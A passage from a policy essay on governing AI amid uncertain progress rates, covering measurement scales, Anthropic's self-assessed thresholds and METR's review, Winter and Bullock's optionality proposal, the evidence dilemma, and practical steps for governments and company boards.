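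A more basic problem with "twice as fast" is that it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same increase in heat. Suppose a time horizon goes from one hour to two in the first four months and from two to four in the next four. Progress has doubled in speed if it is measured in hours, because the gain rose from one hour to two, but its speed has not changed if it is measured in doublings. An ordinary exponential trend would therefore cross a "twice as fast" line when measured in hours but never when measured in doublings.

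Anthropic could reduce this problem by naming the index, the method and the baseline figure before anyone knows the result. The threshold would then be partly a convention, like the definition of a recession, but people could at least agree on whether the company had met it.

A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has an incentive to find that it hasn't. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the published evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for being small and asking coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a listing document, a company has the opposite incentive, because leaving out a risk can lead to lawsuits. The change from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" in November could therefore reflect the type of document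 as well as new evidence.

Outside measurement would help with both problems. Anthropic has since published three kinds of figures about itself, covering how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also promises to let evaluators from several organisations verify such numbers from inside the company. This improves on a staff survey, but METR also had good access for its assessment and still could not publish most of its best evidence.

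A clear threshold is useful only if somebody acts when a model crosses it. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers for reassessment to automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. For example, if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. Models could do something close to this on MirrorCode by June 2026, only months after Sarma and colleagues wrote. A planner using that trigger would have had to reopen the plan almost immediately, which would have been useful given how 2026 went.

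### Building capacity and keeping options open

*Radical Optionality*, by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock, argues that governments should prepare to regulate AI without regulating it heavily yet. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably exceed its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. But competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may not have them when it needs them.

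Their measures include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of new models and secure ways to share information with allies. They also want legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute, which would avoid the problem with the 10^26 threshold. The British government can already test frontier models because it built AISI, and SB 53 already combines reporting with whistleblower protection.

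Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. A simple calculation shows why the case looks so strong. A programme that costs C is worth having if

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance of a disaster, H is the harm it would do, and e is the share of that harm the programme would prevent. Take the $84 million a year that Rosen and Covino want for CAISI, and suppose that it would prevent a tenth of the harm from a $10 billion cyberattack. The money is well spent if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 8.4%. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the chance would only have to be above 0.084%.

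The same arithmetic is the proposal's weak point, because almost any programme passes if H is large enough. Winter and Bullock conclude that virtually anything that improves the odds even slightly will be worth its cost. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify nearly unlimited precaution. They point out that some drawbacks of precaution are hard to see, such as compliance work that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, or research that nobody begins. Mandatory testing, which Winter and Bullock include in their proposal, could have similar drawbacks.

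Governments can also misuse the powers they hold in reserve. Flexible authority would have given US officials a sounder legal basis for withdrawing Fable 5 in June 2026, but it would not have made their reasons for doing so any better. A good version of the proposal would therefore need limits, such as a published standard for emergency orders and an expiry date for each one.

Winter and Bullock can fairly reply that officials without expertise or clear powers improvise rather than do nothing, as they did with the June order. The harder objection, which Sarma and colleagues concede, is that under the shortest credible timelines many of these preparations would not be ready before they were needed. A government should therefore start with whatever works soonest, such as hiring testers and opening a channel for confidential reports.

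### Acting early or late

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people. Winter and Bullock describe the same choice and add that early rules could lock in a bad design.

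The quality of AI measurements makes this dilemma quite concrete. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting a doubling in the pace of progress gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations without one. Suppose that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and that the method catches 90% of real changes. After an alarm, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 37%

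The alarm nearly doubles the official's estimate of the probability that the acceleration is real, but the estimate stays below 50%. A second alarm from an independent measure of the same quality would raise it to 58%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because the available measures test many of the same models.

A 37% probability is too low to justify banning a model but easily high enough to justify hiring more testers. Officials can therefore take small, reversible steps at the first alarm and save drastic ones for stronger evidence. This works only if officials can take the drastic steps quickly once the evidence arrives, so they have to draft the rules, obtain the legal powers and rehearse the decision beforehand.

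Waiting doesn't work for harms that are both sudden and permanent, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model. For these, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building a testing programme a few years too soon. For the labour market, they would let governments wait for layoffs and falling wages before paying to help workers adjust. But expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, so that work has to start earlier.

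### Plans for fast and slow progress

A government can begin with measures that would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving. These are also the most urgent measures if progress is fast. Pathogen surveillance and stocks of protective equipment help against natural epidemics. Expert testers can examine existing models, and whistleblower protection is useful at any rate of progress.

A legislature could also stagger a law's duties, with reporting starting within weeks and licensing or audits later, instead of delaying everything by 18 months. Each of the later duties could have a trigger that obliges the regulator to decide publicly within 30 days whether to bring it forward. If progress is slow, the regulator would keep the original timetable. The trigger should combine compute with test results, since a model trained with little compute can still be dangerous.

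The most useful evidence for a company's board is how well AI does the company's own work. Management could choose about 30 real tasks, keep them private, run each new frontier model on them every quarter, and have staff judge whether the results are usable. Thirty tasks are too few to show a small gain, but a rise from 5 successes to 15 would be hard to miss. In the NACD's 2025 survey, very few boards had set any metrics for AI, so even this would be an improvement. The board could agree in advance to revisit its hiring and investment plans if the number of successes doubles within a year.

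A board should know how many days the company takes to install an urgent security fix. If attackers can use AI to exploit a newly published flaw within hours, a company that takes six weeks is vulnerable whatever the doubling time. Installing fixes faster also helps protect against human attackers.

Long contracts are risky when better AI could make the product obsolete. Suppose a software supplier charges $1 million a year for a three-year contract, or $1.1 million a year for one the company can cancel annually. If the product becomes obsolete after a year, the company pays $3 million under the long contract and $1.1 million under the flexible one. If the product stays useful for all three years, the flexible contract costs $300,000 more. The flexible contract is cheaper on average if the chance that the product becomes obsolete after a year is above about 14%. A board can judge whether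 the chance is higher than that without knowing whether time horizons double every four months or every seven.
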